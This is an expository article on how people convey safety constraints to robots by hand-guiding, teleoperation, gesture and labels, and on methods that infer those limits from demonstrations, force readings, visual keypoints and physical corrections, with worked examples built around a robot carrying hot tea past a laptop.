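# Teaching robots safety constraints by touch, remote control, gesture and label

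## Robot safety constraints and the ways people convey them

A robot safety constraint is a limit that a robot must respect whatever its task, such as a place it may not enter, a speed it may not exceed near a person, or an angle past which it may not tilt a full cup. Manufacturers build in some of these limits. Others depend on the particular home or workshop and the people in it, so someone there has to convey them to the robot. Besides using words, a person can move the robot's body by hand, steer it through a device, point at or mark a place, or judge situations on a screen. Each of these ways of conveying a constraint is called a channel.

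Most work on robot teaching has been about tasks, such as picking up a peg or folding a shirt. Work on safe control has mostly been about keeping a robot within limits that someone had already specified. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, point out that specifying those limits has received less attention than either.

### Goals, preferences and constraints

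Suppose a household robot arm on a wheeled base carries a mug of hot tea from the kitchen counter to someone at the far end of a table. An open laptop lies on the table, and a child is drawing beside it.

For a robot carrying a mug of tea, the goal is to deliver it. *Safe Learning in Robotics*, a review by Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), sets out the standard formulation, in which engineers write a goal as a cost function. This is a number, such as the distance left to travel plus the energy used, that the controller makes as small as it can. Each constraint is a separate function *c* of the robot's state and commands, and the robot is within the limit as long as *c* ≤ 0. If the mug spills when it tilts more than 15 degrees, *c* is the current tilt minus 15, and the robot may not let *c* rise above zero to save time or energy.

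The person waiting for the tea may also like the robot to close cupboard doors behind it, which is a preference rather than a constraint. *Learning Human Preferences Over Robot Behavior as Soft Planning Constraints* (Narcomey, Tsoi and colleagues, 2024) borrows a definition from the planning literature: a preference is a condition the user would like to see met "but is prepared to accept if it is not satisfied", because meeting it takes too much effort or conflicts with something else. The paper's "hard constraints" are requirements of the task, such as passing the cook every ingredient in the recipe, so they are closer to goals than to safety limits. The spill limit is a constraint because no one would accept scalding the child to get hot tea, whereas they could accept an open cupboard.

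The 2021 review classifies constraints by strictness. Hard constraints hold at every moment, probabilistic constraints hold with at least a stated probability *p*, and soft constraints let the robot exceed the limit by some amount ε but add a penalty to its cost function when it does. A robot will therefore exceed a soft limit if the gain outweighs the penalty. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends hard limits where a single violation would be catastrophic, and soft ones where the robot can recover, such as after slightly exceeding a speed limit. However, hard limits need an accurate model of the robot and make its behavior more conservative, and sometimes no available command satisfies all of them at once.

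### Kinds of constraint

The simplest kind of constraint is the no-go area. Some no-go areas are fixed, like the top of a staircase. Others depend on an object and on what the robot is holding. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that keeps a cup of water from passing over a laptop. The system stores the pair "laptop, above", takes the laptop's shape from a 3D camera scan and extends it upward beyond the robot's reach. The column of air over the laptop becomes a no-go area for the cup, but a dry sponge may still pass through it. Ordinary collision avoidance would not enforce this limit, because there is nothing in the column to hit. When people steered the arm with a cup of water over a table with a laptop and books, it broke at least one limit in 59 percent of time steps with no safeguard, in 42 percent with collision avoidance alone,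 and in none when the system also enforced the limits on where the cup could go.

Tilt and posture limits concern the angle of the gripper or the shape of the whole arm. They can be awkward to make absolute. In the same system, the rule that keeps a cup upright is a penalty on rotation, because a strict rule could leave the controller with no permitted command. Tilt also affects how quickly an arm can safely stop. If the arm with the tea stopped as fast as possible, it could spill the tea and burn the child. Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, cite an experiment in which an arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds, tilted the water by 22.3 degrees and spilled it. A controller that took the liquid's motion into account needed 0.87 seconds and kept the tilt to 5.3 degrees.

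Limits on speed and distance usually go together. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* describes a "caution" setting that slows the arm as it nears a boundary. In one demonstration, the setting cut the permitted approach speed to a quarter of normal. According to IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety firm, the 2025 edition of the industrial robot standard ISO 10218-2 now includes the earlier specification for robots that share a workspace with people. The standard covers speed and separation monitoring, in which the robot slows or stops when a person comes too close.

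Another arrangement in that standard, power and force limiting, allows contact but caps how hard the robot may press. Unlike the other quantities, contact force does not show reliably on camera, so the robot needs force sensors in its wrist or joints, or touch sensors in its fingers. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of the data that robots learn from, notes that a robot can complete its task while slipping or squeezing an object too hard, and that a test counting only completed tasks will not reveal this.

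Conditional rules apply any of these limits only in certain circumstances, such as banning knives when a child is in the room. The circumstance may be a property of the object; for example, a robot should move a full cup differently near electronics than an empty one. It may also be a past event. Tsai and colleagues give the example of a tool that the robot may reuse only after somebody has cleaned it. To follow this rule, the robot has to keep track of which tool is dirty after moving on to another task, and determine whether the cleaning worked, not just whether it began.

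### Why designers cannot write every limit in advance

Xie and colleagues use a restaurant robot to illustrate two difficulties in defining what is safe. The first is that the boundary between safe and unsafe is often hard to model. Whether a tray of food spills depends on the robot's speed, how the weight is distributed on the tray and what the robot meets on its way. The second is that people differ in what feels safe, so one diner may be content with a robot a foot or two away while another wants it farther off.

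Research on personal space supports the second reason. *SensHRPS* (2025) reports that preferred distances change with a robot's size, direction of movement, facial expressiveness and social role, so a comfortable distance measured in one setting does not easily carry over to another. *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot Pedestrian Encounters* (2026) cites findings that pedestrians want more room and feel less at ease as a robot goes faster. A robot can also be physically safe without feeling safe to people. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026) describes a method that adjusted a robot arm's safety margin to the uncertainty in predicted human hand movements. The method reduced intrusions into the safety zone about tenfold, but the study did not measure how safe people felt. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) observe in *Physical Interaction as Communication* that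 what a person wants from a robot can change between tasks and from day to day.

A language model could write the limits, since most of them are common sense. Brunke and colleagues did this in 2024 with GPT-4o, because writing rules by hand for every object and scene is tedious. On a benchmark of just over 50 constraints, asking about one object and relation at a time recovered 99 percent of the correct limits, but only 60 percent of the limits the model proposed were correct. Newer models may well do better. Still, there is evidence that finding the right limit is harder than obeying it. Tsai and colleagues discuss CORE, a navigation system that infers rules from camera images, and report that its remaining failures in 30 trials with a four-legged robot came from misreading the situation or putting the boundary in the wrong place, not from failing to enforce a correct one. A robot also can't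 infer from common sense that a particular family keeps its study off limits, so somebody has to convey that.

### The four channels

In physical guidance, the person takes hold of the robot and moves it. The arm needs gravity compensation, a mode in which the motors carry the arm's own weight so that it feels light. In *How Should We Teach Robots?* (Vanc, Behrens and colleagues, 2026), people guided an arm this way and worked the gripper with a button while the system recorded the arm's pose, the gripper's state and a camera view. A complete motion recorded this way is called a demonstration. A person can also push the arm while it moves by itself. This is called a correction, and it requires the robot to sense the force of the push. Losey and colleagues note that conventional controllers treat such a push as a disturbance, so the arm gives way and then returns to its planned path as soon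 as the person lets go. Their own method treats the push as information about what the person wants. Physical guidance needs little extra hardware, but it takes effort, works poorly for heavy or mobile robots, and puts the teacher within the robot's reach.

In teleoperation, a person moves the robot with a device instead of guiding its arm by hand. *A User Study on the Suitability of Teleoperation Interfaces* (2026) describes a typical arrangement, in which software turns the movements of a 3D mouse (a knob that the user can push and twist in every direction) or a virtual-reality controller into velocities for the robot's gripper, three for moving it and three for rotating it. With a gamepad, the user has to break the motion into separate movements and turns. A more direct and more expensive option is a pair of matching arms, where the robot copies the joint angles of a "leader" arm that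 the operator moves by hand. *U-ARM* (2025) lists the price of a virtual-reality headset as about $500 and that of ALOHA, a well-known two-armed leader-follower system, as $24,000. As in physical guidance, the recording contains the robot's own motion and camera images. Teleoperation is less direct, however, since according to *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* general-purpose devices can add delay and reduce precision. People also use these devices for a takeover, in which they temporarily control the robot themselves because it is heading for trouble.

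A person can use a gesture to indicate a place without moving the robot, for example by pointing at a rug or tracing the edge of a play area. The robot needs a camera or hand-tracking sensor to record the hand's position and direction, and a map of the room in which to place the result. Researchers also use "gesture" to describe steering a robot arm with hand movements. In one method that Vanc and colleagues call "gesture-based", closing the hand engages control, the gripper follows the hand through the air, and opening the hand releases it. This is teleoperation with a sensor in place of a joystick, so findings about it are weak evidence of how well people can point out a no-go area. Both uses work less well when the sensor loses sight of the hand.

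A label is a judgement that a person enters through an interface, usually a screen. It may be the word "unsafe" attached to a moment in a video, an image of an outcome that must not happen, or a choice between two motions. Narcomey and colleagues use choices between motions. The user watches the robot do a task in two ways and picks one, or neither, and the system stores both motions with the answer. The person doesn't need strength or skill in driving a robot, and can label a spill that happened only in simulation, but can judge only what the system shows.

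### Measuring the effort of teaching

Studies that compare channels nearly always ask people how hard the work was, and most use the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which Sandra Hart developed at NASA in the 1980s. It has six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and how well the person thinks they performed. Pahr and Di Bartolomeo (2025), in *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies*, describe the full procedure. The person first sees all 15 possible pairs of scales and picks from each pair the one that contributed more to the load. They then rate every scale from 0 to 100. The number of times a person picked a scale is its weight *w*, and with *r* for the rating the score is

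score = (*w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*₆*r*₆) / 15.

Many researchers skip the paired comparisons and take the plain average, called "raw" TLX. This can change the score considerably. Among the seven people who completed the full version in Pahr and Di Bartolomeo's small survey, the same ratings gave a weighted score of 65 and a raw score of 52. Other researchers change the questions. Vanc and colleagues used scales from 1 to 7 and left out time pressure. Some studies of screen work drop physical demand, which would be a poor idea when comparing labels with hand-guiding. After such changes, scores are useful mainly for comparisons within a study, not between studies.

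There are also doubts about the original index. The HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025), an entry in a catalogue of questionnaires for human-robot interaction, credits the index with 38 percent of the steps recommended for designing a scale. Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025), in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, compared it with a newer workload questionnaire on a computer task and found little evidence that the two agreed or that they detected the differences researchers care about. The index also measures only the teacher's experience, so a person may find a channel effortless and feel satisfied with the result even though the robot has learned the wrong limit.

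### From a signal to an enforced limit

Someone who wants a robot arm to keep hot drinks away from a laptop has to choose a way to convey that limit, such as pushing the arm aside as it approaches the table. The push gives the robot only a direction and a force, from which it must infer the rule that would explain them.

A robot represents safety constraints in terms of features, which are measurable properties of a motion, such as the tilt of a mug it is carrying, the mug's height above the table, or its distance from the nearest person. The set of constraints that the robot can build from its features is its hypothesis space. If no feature measures what lies underneath the mug, then "not above the laptop" is outside the hypothesis space, and the robot can't learn it no matter how many times a person pushes the arm away. The robot may instead learn another rule that fits the pushes, such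 as staying farther from people. Xie and colleagues suggest starting with a few features and adding more until the user is satisfied, and their method can report when no limit in its hypothesis space fits the corrections.

Even with good features, a person's answer can be ambiguous. In an example from Narcomey and colleagues, a user prefers a motion in which the robot closes the cupboards and serves the snacks first over one in which it does neither. The robot cannot tell from this answer whether the user cares about the cupboards, the snacks or both. A wrong guess about a preference causes some annoyance, but a wrong guess about a safety constraint may lead the robot to cause the harm that the person was trying to prevent.

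Robots often enforce their limits with a safety filter, a layer between the controller and the motors that checks each command and alters any that would break a constraint. The filter that Brunke and colleagues built does this 45 times a second, replacing each unsafe command with the closest permitted one. It works the same way whether the command comes from a person with a joystick or from a learned program.

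A filter enforces only the rule it has, so somebody still has to test the result. Tsai and colleagues distinguish four things: the requirement a person has in mind (do not spill the drink on a person or an animal), the rule stored in the robot, the observations the robot relies on, and the physical outcome. The stored rule may not cover a dog in the room, or the robot may act on observations that are seconds old. In either case, every command can pass the check and the hot drink can still burn the dog. They therefore want tests to measure the physical outcome, including how much liquid lands where.

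Safety limits also raise the question of who may change them later. A homeowner's restriction, a guest's request and the text of a warning label can all reach a robot as language. Tsai and colleagues argue that current models that turn images and instructions into motion generally have no protected way of ranking these inputs. They propose giving a robot its tasks and its safety requirements through separate inputs, with an outside check on who may alter the requirements. If a homeowner has closed off a room and a guest asks for something inside it, the robot would treat the request as a proposed task, and the restriction would still apply.

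## Demonstrating safe motion and inferring the limit behind it

A person can teach a robot to keep hot drinks away from a laptop by guiding it through safe ways to carry a mug. They move the mug from the counter to the far end of the table a few times, going round the laptop each time, while the robot records. The robot then has to infer where the mug may not go, so that it also avoids those places on routes nobody has demonstrated.

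### Recording a demonstration

During teleoperation, the robot can record both its motion and the commands it receives. A hand-guided recording contains the arm's path but not the commands that would make the robot follow it. For inferring limits, these missing commands matter more than differences in how well people handle each device, because some inference methods need both the path and the commands. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018), for example, uses sequences of states and the corresponding control inputs.

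To recover the commands, the robot can replay the path, following the recorded joint angles under its own power and logging what its controller sends to the motors. The replay also shows whether the arm can repeat the motion unaided, since a person can drag an arm faster than its motors would move it. Replaying the path slowly with an empty mug is safest, because the robot has not learned the limit yet. The alternative is to calculate the commands from a model of how the robot moves, but their accuracy depends on the accuracy of the model.

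The teacher can record a continuous path or only a few key poses. *Trajectories and Keyframes for Kinesthetic Teaching* (Akgun, Cakmak and colleagues, 2012) compared the two methods by having 34 students with no robotics experience guide the right arm of Simon, a humanoid robot. For a continuous path, the robot stored the whole movement. For key poses, it stored the arm's position only when the teacher said "Record frame", and later joined the positions with smooth curves. The tasks included putting a block through a hole without touching the blocks around it. With continuous paths, 16 people taught their task successfully and 9 partly succeeded, compared with 9 and 14 for key poses.

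Teachers using key poses often forgot to record the poses that would take the arm around an obstacle, and added them after watching the robot hit something. The researchers had not explicitly told the teachers to avoid collisions, so some were content if the robot reached its goal despite hitting something. The teachers in the study were teaching tasks, but the mistake would be worse when teaching a safety constraint. If the teacher does not record the detour around the laptop, the robot has no evidence of it and may pass straight over the keyboard as it moves between two poses. Simon also moved between key poses at a constant average speed, so a teacher could not use the poses to convey a speed limit.

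Continuous paths were also quicker to record, taking 19 seconds on average compared with 34 for key poses. However, they include every wobble, and people practiced more before recording them. Two animation experts rated gestures such as a salute closer to perfect when people had taught them with key poses. Akgun and colleagues later combined the two methods, so a teacher can record single poses for some parts of a motion and a continuous path for others. For the mug, a teacher could record key poses at the counter and the far end of the table, and a continuous path past the laptop.

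### What safe demonstrations leave open

The central difficulty is that safe demonstrations contain no violations, since nobody wants to spill tea on a laptop to show the robot what to avoid. The robot learns that the places it visited are safe, but the teacher may have avoided the others because they are dangerous or because there was no reason to go there.

Suppose a robot moves around a floor of 10 by 10 squares, one square at a time and never diagonally. One rectangle of squares is a no-go area, but the robot does not know its size or position. Any two of the 11 vertical grid lines and any two of the 11 horizontal ones define a rectangle, so there are 55 × 55 = 3,025 possibilities. The teacher starts the robot at the left end of the bottom row, moves it up to the second row immediately, takes it all the way across, and brings it down to the right end of the bottom row.

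Every square on that route must be safe, which rules out any rectangle that touches the second row or a bottom corner. That leaves 2,016 rectangles, with 1,980 in the eight rows above and 36 in the bottom row between the corners. The demonstration has eliminated only a third of the possibilities.

The robot can rule out many more possible no-go areas if it assumes that the teacher took a shortest safe path. The teacher's route took 11 moves, while going straight along the bottom row would have taken 9. If the whole bottom row were safe, the teacher would have gone straight, so the no-go area must cover part of it. That leaves only the 36 rectangles in the bottom row.

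### Treating cheaper paths as unsafe

Chou and colleagues turned this reasoning into a general method. It requires the task's cost function, such as path length, and a model of which motions the robot can physically make. For each demonstration, the robot generates feasible, lower-cost paths between the same start and goal. It does this by repeatedly changing a path by a random amount in a random direction while staying within the set of such paths. Each of these paths must break the unknown constraint somewhere, or the teacher would have chosen it.

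The robot then divides the space into cells and gives each cell *z* a value *O*(*z*), which is 1 if the cell is forbidden and 0 if it is safe. The recordings impose two conditions:

- along every demonstrated path, the values of *O*(*z*) add up to 0
- along every cheaper path, they add up to at least 1

A solver looks for values that meet both conditions. A long path that is more efficient than the demonstration does little to locate the forbidden cell, which could be anywhere along it. The method therefore changes only short stretches of the demonstration. If only one point differs from the safe path, that point must be the forbidden one. *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2019) uses the same technique.

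Chou and colleagues used a 5 by 5 grid with a U-shaped forbidden region to measure the benefit of considering more efficient paths that the demonstrator did not take. Any combination of cells could be the forbidden region, which gives more than 33 million candidates. When they used only the fact that visited cells are safe, one demonstration left 262,144 candidates and four left 256. When they also used the more efficient paths, one demonstration left 11,648 and four left 3.

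No further demonstration could distinguish between those last three candidates. To prove that a point is forbidden, the robot needs a shorter path on which every other point is known to be safe, so it can only prove this for points within one step of the region's edge, and sometimes not even for those. Suppose the no-go area on the 10 by 10 floor covers columns 5 to 7 of the bottom row. A second demonstration, from column 4 to column 8 by way of the second row, cuts the 36 rectangles to 6. The robot cannot narrow them further, because any shorter path crosses all three squares, and from that it can learn only that at least one of them is forbidden.

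How the robot treats the remaining explanations is therefore a safety decision. Chou and colleagues call a square guaranteed unsafe when every remaining explanation forbids it. No square in the example qualifies, so a robot that avoided only guaranteed-unsafe squares would drive into the no-go area. A cautious robot should avoid every square that at least one remaining explanation forbids. In the example, it would avoid exactly columns 5 to 7, but after the first demonstration alone it would have avoided all eight squares between the corners.

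The same reasoning works on features other than position. In a simulation of a wheeled robot on hilly ground, the limit was the steepest slope the robot could drive on without slipping. The method recovered that limit exactly from one path, because slope was one of its features and the planner that produced the path kept to the limit.

### When the detour had another cause

People avoid the shortest path for many reasons. The teacher on the 10 by 10 floor may have used the second row because the arm was awkward to hold lower down, or because a chair was temporarily in the way. The real no-go area might then be a 3 by 3 block in the middle of the floor, which is one of the 1,980 rectangles the robot has rejected.

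The robot now avoids harmless squares in the bottom row, which adds two moves to its route. It also treats the upper eight rows as entirely safe, and will drive through the block whenever that is the shortest route. More demonstrations of the same habit would not reveal the mistake, but a demonstration straight along the bottom row would, because no rectangle could then fit both recordings. The mistake comes partly from assuming exactly one no-go area. If the robot allowed for several, it would treat the upper rows as undecided.

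Chou and colleagues also tested a version for imperfect teachers, using people's steering in a driving simulator. If a person's path had cost *c*, the robot treated paths with a cost below 0.9*c* as certainly unsafe. Between 0.9*c* and *c*, the probability of being unsafe fell steadily from 1 to 0. The resulting map had the largest error of all their experiments, though it still located the obstacle. This adjustment allows for small inefficiencies, but not for a teacher who deliberately takes a longer route for some other reason.

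A better remedy is to learn what the teacher does when the limit does not matter. In *DEMONSTRATE*, Rickenbach, Lee and colleagues (2025) first learn the cost function from demonstrations in which the unsafe region does not affect the best path, and then infer the limit from demonstrations in which it does. They call collecting both sets cumbersome. In their tests, a controller produced 20 simulated demonstrations for each of 90 small tasks. At home, a person could record the mug's route a few times with the laptop on the table and a few times without it. The laptop probably does not explain a detour that appears in both sets.

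### Finding the constraints that make demonstrations likely

The cheaper-path method does not say which of the remaining explanations to prefer. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rank them by how well each one predicts what the teacher did. They suppose that a teacher usually picks good paths and occasionally picks poor ones, so that the probability of a path is

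P(path) = exp(*β* × reward) / *Z*.

The reward is higher for lower-cost paths, and *β* measures how closely the teacher keeps to the best ones. *Z* is the sum of exp(*β* × reward) over all permitted paths, which makes the probabilities add to 1. A constraint removes paths from that sum, so each remaining path becomes more likely. The best constraint removes the most probability without removing any demonstrated path.

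Suppose the teacher on the 10 by 10 floor picks at random among the shortest safe paths. If only the fifth square of the bottom row is forbidden, there are 20 such paths, because the teacher can step up anywhere before that square and come down anywhere after it. The demonstrated route therefore has a probability of 1 in 20. If all eight squares between the corners are forbidden, it is the only shortest safe path and has a probability of 1. This makes the wide rectangle 20 times as likely as the single square, which is sensible because someone avoiding only one square would not need to stay in the second row for the whole crossing.

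The ranking also favors severe limits. If the robot may consider any set of states and actions, the most likely constraint forbids everything the teacher did not do. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents the method with a penalty on the size of the constraint set. Scobee and Sastry limit the candidate constraints to single states, actions and features. The robot starts with no constraints and keeps adding whichever one removes the most probability, until another would barely improve its predictions. This search always removes at least 63 percent of the probability that the best set of the same size would remove.

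However, a set of constraints can predict the demonstrations well without covering the dangerous area. If the teacher nearly always takes a shortest path, this procedure would mark only two squares on the 10 by 10 floor, the ones next to the bottom corners. The demonstrated route is then the only shortest path left, so marking the six squares between those two would barely improve the predictions. If the robot later had to put something down in the middle of the bottom row, no constraint would stop it.

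Scobee and Sastry saw something similar with 16 volunteers. They learned the walkers' normal behavior from recordings with the floor clear, then recorded them walking around an obstacle. The method found the obstacle in the middle but missed some of its squares and wrongly marked three free ones. A lower stopping threshold would have filled in more of the obstacle at the risk of more false limits. In simulations, false limits were common with fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, which is a concern because few people will want to demonstrate a route ten times.

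Mistakes in the demonstrations also cause problems. The method never selects a constraint that any demonstration breaks, so if the teacher once lets the mug swing over the edge of the laptop, the robot will treat that spot as permitted. Somebody has to remove such recordings before the method is applied.

### Using force to recognize contact

Some limits come from the way an object moves. A hinged lever can only turn about its axis, and a drawer can only slide. A robot that misjudges this may pull the object in a direction it cannot move and damage it. Subramani, Zinn and Gleicher (2018), in *Inferring geometric constraints in human demonstrations*, show why a record of positions is often not enough to identify such a limit. A hand opening a door moves in an arc, but it could follow the same arc while wiping a table or moving through empty air.

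Force readings distinguish these cases because each kind of contact exerts a different force on the object. Apart from friction, a fixed contact does no work on the object, so the force times the velocity, plus the torque times the rotation speed, must equal zero. A flat surface can push only at right angles to itself. A hinge can also pull toward its axis, so an inward pull during the arc is evidence of a hinge. In empty air there is no contact force.

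The method of Subramani, Zinn and Gleicher fits each type of contact in a library to the recorded positions. For each type, it calculates the possible contact forces, subtracts friction along the direction of motion, and checks how much of the measured force remains unexplained. In 98 trials by two people, overall accuracy without the force checks was 57 percent. With them, the method recognized hinges and flat contacts every time, and fixed points, such as a ball joint, in 75 percent of trials.

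In *A Method for Constraint Inference Using Pose and Wrench Measurements*, Subramani, Hagenow and colleagues (2020) repeated the comparison with nine newcomers, who used tongs fitted with force sensors. From motion alone, the method chose the correct contact type out of eight 52 percent of the time. A penalty on the more general types raised this to 73 percent, and adding force measurements raised it to 87 percent. These figures exclude cases where the geometry did not fit properly, so they measure only the choice of type. In a more natural test, participants made espresso by sliding a cup, opening a drawer and closing a lever. The full system identified 37 of 48 contacts correctly.

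Force measurements help most when the object can move in many ways and the demonstration is short. They added little for drawers, because a force along the direction of sliding could be friction. When a person guides a robot arm by hand, the sensor has to be between the hand and the tool, or it will measure the person's push along with the contact force. The result shows in which directions the robot will meet resistance, but somebody still has to decide how hard it may press. Neither study had a robot repeat the task.

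### Learning limits from points on objects

The methods so far need someone to supply the relevant quantities, such as grid squares or slopes. *Learning Keypoint Constraints from Visual Demonstrations for Safe Motion Planning* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a way to get these quantities from a camera that also measures depth. Software outlines the objects in the first image, picks a few recognizable points on each, and tracks these keypoints in three dimensions. A neural network learns how the keypoints move in response to commands. The robot considers two kinds of constraint: a minimum distance between a keypoint and the center of an object, and a limit on how far the line between two keypoints may lean.

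To find the right distance or angle, the method looks for places where a limit seems to hold the path back, as a post keeps a stretched rubber band from shortening. If a demonstrated path bends around an object and any small shortcut would bring it closer, the path's closest distance to the object is probably the limit. The method expresses this idea mathematically with the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, which describe a path that no small permitted change can improve. Finally, the method discards any constraint that it could loosen while still explaining the demonstrations just as well.

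Qiu and colleagues compared this method with three other keypoint methods on two simulated tasks, with 1,000 trials of each. In one, a small car avoided an obstacle, and in the other, an arm carried a cup past one. K-VIL imitates how keypoints move, ReKep uses a vision-language model to propose relations between them, and MBIRL learns a cost function without hard limits. Every method reached the goal in every trial.

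| Method | Car avoided obstacle | Arm avoided obstacle | Car kept inferred distance | Arm kept inferred distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| K-VIL | 99.7% | 97.1% | 18.4% | 63.5% |
| ReKep | 60.8% | 97.7% | 0% | 64.9% |
| MBIRL | 7.0% | 2.1% | 0% | 0.3% |

The obstacle-avoidance columns give the fairer comparison, since the other methods were not trying to keep the distance inferred from the demonstrations. K-VIL came close to the new method on that measure. MBIRL's results suggest that a learned cost function by itself is a poor substitute for a limit. In 100 simulated trials with a rope, which is harder to predict, the new method avoided the obstacle 92 percent of the time.

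On real robots the method succeeded in every trial, but there were only five or six trials per task. A robot that failed one time in four would still complete five trials without failing about a quarter of the time. The distances the method learned on real robots were off by 0.4 to 4.5 centimeters. Underestimates are the dangerous errors, and they do occur. In one additional simulation, the method learned a distance of 57.2 centimeters when the true one was 58.8. The planner adds a margin for errors in predicting motion, and can add another for errors in the learned distance.

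Tracking errors make the learned limit less accurate. With random errors of about 5 centimeters in the keypoints, the learned distance was off by 7.4 centimeters on average. Missing data had less effect. When the researchers deleted half of the observations from a real recording of the car and interpolated to fill the gaps, the distance changed by less than a centimeter.

Two of the tasks, pouring from a cup and placing a hammer on a shelf, used recordings of a person's own movements. The recordings contained no robot commands, so Qiu and colleagues reconstructed commands by treating the motion as that of a point whose velocity can be set directly. This spares the teacher from handling the robot, but inferring the constraint still requires knowing what the teacher was trying to minimize. The method normally assumes that people keep the keypoints' movement small, and this was also one of the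 three objectives it could choose from when the researchers gave it a choice. If someone carries a mug the long way around a table to avoid a draft, the robot may still infer that something on the table is off limits.

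## Correcting a moving robot by pushing it

To demonstrate a motion, a teacher has to carry out all of it, including the parts the robot already does well. If a robot arm carries a mug competently but passes over a laptop on the way, the teacher can correct it faster by letting it move and pushing it aside at the laptop. But a push lasts only a second or two and changes many aspects of the motion at once, so it gives the robot much less information than a full demonstration.

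### A push as a disturbance or as information

Most robot arms that work close to people use impedance control, which makes the arm behave as if a spring and a damper connected it to its planned path. The motors apply

torque = *K* × (planned position − actual position) + *B* × (planned velocity − actual velocity),

where *K* is the stiffness of the spring and *B* the strength of the damping. With a low *K*, the arm gives way easily, but the spring still returns it to its original path over the laptop.

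Losey and colleagues keep this controller but let the push change the plan. Their robot gives every path *ξ* a score,

*R*(*ξ*) = *θ*₁Φ₁(*ξ*) + *θ*₂Φ₂(*ξ*) + …,

where each Φ is the total of one feature along the path and each *θ* is the weight on that feature. The robot follows the path with the highest score. It has the features from the start, but has to learn the weights from the person.

When someone pushes the arm, the robot first estimates the path that the person would have preferred. The push acts at one moment, but the person presumably wants the neighboring parts of the path to move too. The robot therefore bends its planned path *ξ*ᵣ into an intended path

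*ξ*ₕ = *ξ*ᵣ + *μA*⁻¹*U*.

Here *U* is the push at the moment it happens and zero at all other times, and *μ* sets how far the path moves. The matrix *A* links each point to its neighbors while the two ends stay in place. If the path has three points between its ends and the push moves the middle one by 20 centimeters, the other two each move by 10.

The robot then looks for weights that make the intended path score higher than the planned one. It could make the gap as large as it liked by inflating the weights, so the method subtracts a penalty for moving far from the old ones. For a single push, the robot maximizes

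*R*(*ξ*ₕ) − *R*(*ξ*ᵣ) − ‖*θ* − *θ*ₒₗd‖² / 2*α*.

Setting the derivative with respect to *θ* to zero gives the update

*θ*ₙₑw = *θ*ₒₗd + *α*(Φ(*ξ*ₕ) − Φ(*ξ*ᵣ)).

Each weight changes by the difference in its feature between the two paths, multiplied by a learning rate *α*. The robot then plans a new path with the new weights and follows it for the rest of the task.

### One update with numbers

Suppose the mug passes the center of the laptop at a sideways distance *d*, measured in units of 10 centimeters. A detour costs *d*², and the weight on that cost stays fixed. The other feature is closeness to the laptop, which is 3 − *d* and reaches zero at 30 centimeters. With *θ* as the weight on closeness, the score is

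*R* = −*d*² + *θ*(3 − *d*).

At first *θ* is 0, so the best path has *d* = 0 and goes straight over the laptop. Someone pushes the mug 20 centimeters to the side. Closeness falls from 3 on the planned path to 1 on the intended path, a difference of −2. With *α* = 1, the weight *θ* changes from 0 to −2. The score is now −*d*² − 2(3 − *d*), which is highest at *d* = 1, so the robot replans to pass 10 centimeters from the center.

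That is only half as far as the person pushed it. If they push it out to 20 centimeters again, *θ* becomes −3 and the new distance is 15 centimeters. A third push gives 17.5 centimeters, and each further push halves the remaining gap. With *α* = 2, the first push would have been enough, but a high learning rate also magnifies the effect of a clumsy push.

Because the push changed the weight as well as this path, the robot will also keep away from a second laptop farther along the table. Losey and colleagues compared this robot with one that bends its path after each push but learns no weights. In simulation, the learning robot avoided a laptop without help after four corrections, while the other needed more corrections and more effort from the simulated person.

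### Weights can be traded off

A learned weight is not strictly a safety constraint. Suppose *θ* has reached −4, so that the mug passes 20 centimeters from the center of the laptop, as the person wanted. Someone then puts a vase beside the laptop, which doubles the penalty for going around. The score becomes −2*d*² − 4(3 − *d*), which is highest at *d* = 1, so the mug now passes 10 centimeters from the center, probably over the keyboard, although nobody has told the robot that the laptop matters less.

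A hard limit of *d* ≥ 2 would have held however long the detour, and if no path satisfied it, the robot would have had to stop. Learning such a limit from pushes requires a different method, such as the one Xie and colleagues developed. The methods in the rest of this section learn weights, features or scores, so they teach a robot something closer to a strong preference. That may be enough to keep a cup low over a table, but it is a poor way to keep boiling water away from a child.

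### Testing a robot that learns from pushes

Losey and colleagues tested their method with ten people, all with technical backgrounds, and a seven-jointed robot arm carrying a cup. In one task the robot failed to keep the cup upright, in another it carried the cup too high above the table, and in the third it passed over a laptop. Each person worked with both a learning robot and one that used only impedance control. They showed each person the robot's original path and the desired one, and asked them to correct the robot with as little contact as possible.

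People pushed the learning robot with less force and for less time than the other robot, and its motion came closer to the desired path. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated how well it understood what they wanted at 5.10, compared with 1.70 for the other robot. They rated it as a collaborator at 4.80, compared with 1.80. These gaps are large, but the other robot could not learn at all.

People found the learning robot's response (rated 4.70) no easier to anticipate than the response under impedance control (4.90), and the difference was well within chance. One participant said that after a hard enough push the learning robot would sometimes "fall into another mode" and then do things correctly. This unpredictability is a drawback for anyone teaching a safety constraint, who needs to know how a push has changed what the robot will do next time.

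A person pushing the arm can feel from its resistance where it was heading. Losey and colleagues preserve this resistance by making the robot replan the whole path from the start. If each new plan began at the arm's current position, the arm would not resist. They measured only how closely the robot followed a path they had chosen, and did not test whether it still avoided the laptop on other routes.

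### Unintended teaching

It is hard to change just one thing about the position of an arm with seven joints. Someone who presses down on the gripper to lower a cup will often tilt it as well. The update treats both changes as intentional, so the robot learns that the person wants the cup lower and tilted. The person then has to push again to undo what the robot learned about the tilt.

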